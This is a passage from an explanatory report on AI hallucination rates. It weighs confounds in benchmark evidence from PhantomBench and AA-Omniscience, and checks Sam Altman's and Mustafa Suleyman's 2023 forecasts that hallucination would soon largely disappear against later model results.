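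Comparing models in one family removes only some of these differences. In the Qwen3 family, the sudden rise in hallucination between 14 and 32 billion parameters coincides with a change in training. According to Alibaba's technical report, the models up to 14 billion parameters learned from the outputs of larger models, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through its own reinforcement learning. The PhantomBench results can't show whether the rise came from size or from this difference in training.

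The history of AA-Omniscience has the same problem. Net scores rose soon after Artificial Analysis began to publish a measure that penalises wrong answers, as one would expect if scoring shapes training. But accuracy rose over the same months, and developers' customers were also complaining about errors. The experiments that changed only a model's reward for abstaining are better evidence about the effect of scoring. A comparable experiment on size would give models of several sizes the same training data and post-training, then measure correct answers, errors and abstentions separately.

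Benchmarks also change as models improve. Artificial Analysis removes questions once they become too easy. This keeps the test useful for comparing current models, but its error rates can stay high while everyday errors become rarer. Users may also give better models harder work, in which case the share of false answers they see may fall more slowly than it does on a fixed set of questions. The register of court cases can't show whether this has happened.

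The evidence that larger models get worse by a greater amount during a long answer is consistent with the general improvement, because the largest Qwen3 model still ended with the lowest share of unsupported claims.

### Forecasts that the problem would soon disappear

In June 2023, Sam Altman told an audience in India that OpenAI would make hallucination much less of a problem in about a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. That meant roughly between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025.

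Altman was wrong that people would stop talking about hallucination. The o3 and o4-mini results appeared within the two years he gave and drew attention because hallucination had increased. His prediction that the problem would be much smaller is harder to judge because he didn't name a test. On AA-Omniscience, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 24% of questions right and 45% wrong. GPT-5, released a year later, got 41% right and 49% wrong. A larger share of the answers GPT-5 gave were correct, but more than half were still wrong.

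Suleyman's forecast came closest to being true for well-documented subjects, if OpenAI's LongFact figure of about 1% is accurate. It was clearly wrong for difficult questions. In November 2025, 33 of the 36 models on AA-Omniscience gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 5% of the questions wrong, but it still failed to give a fully correct answer to about 40%.
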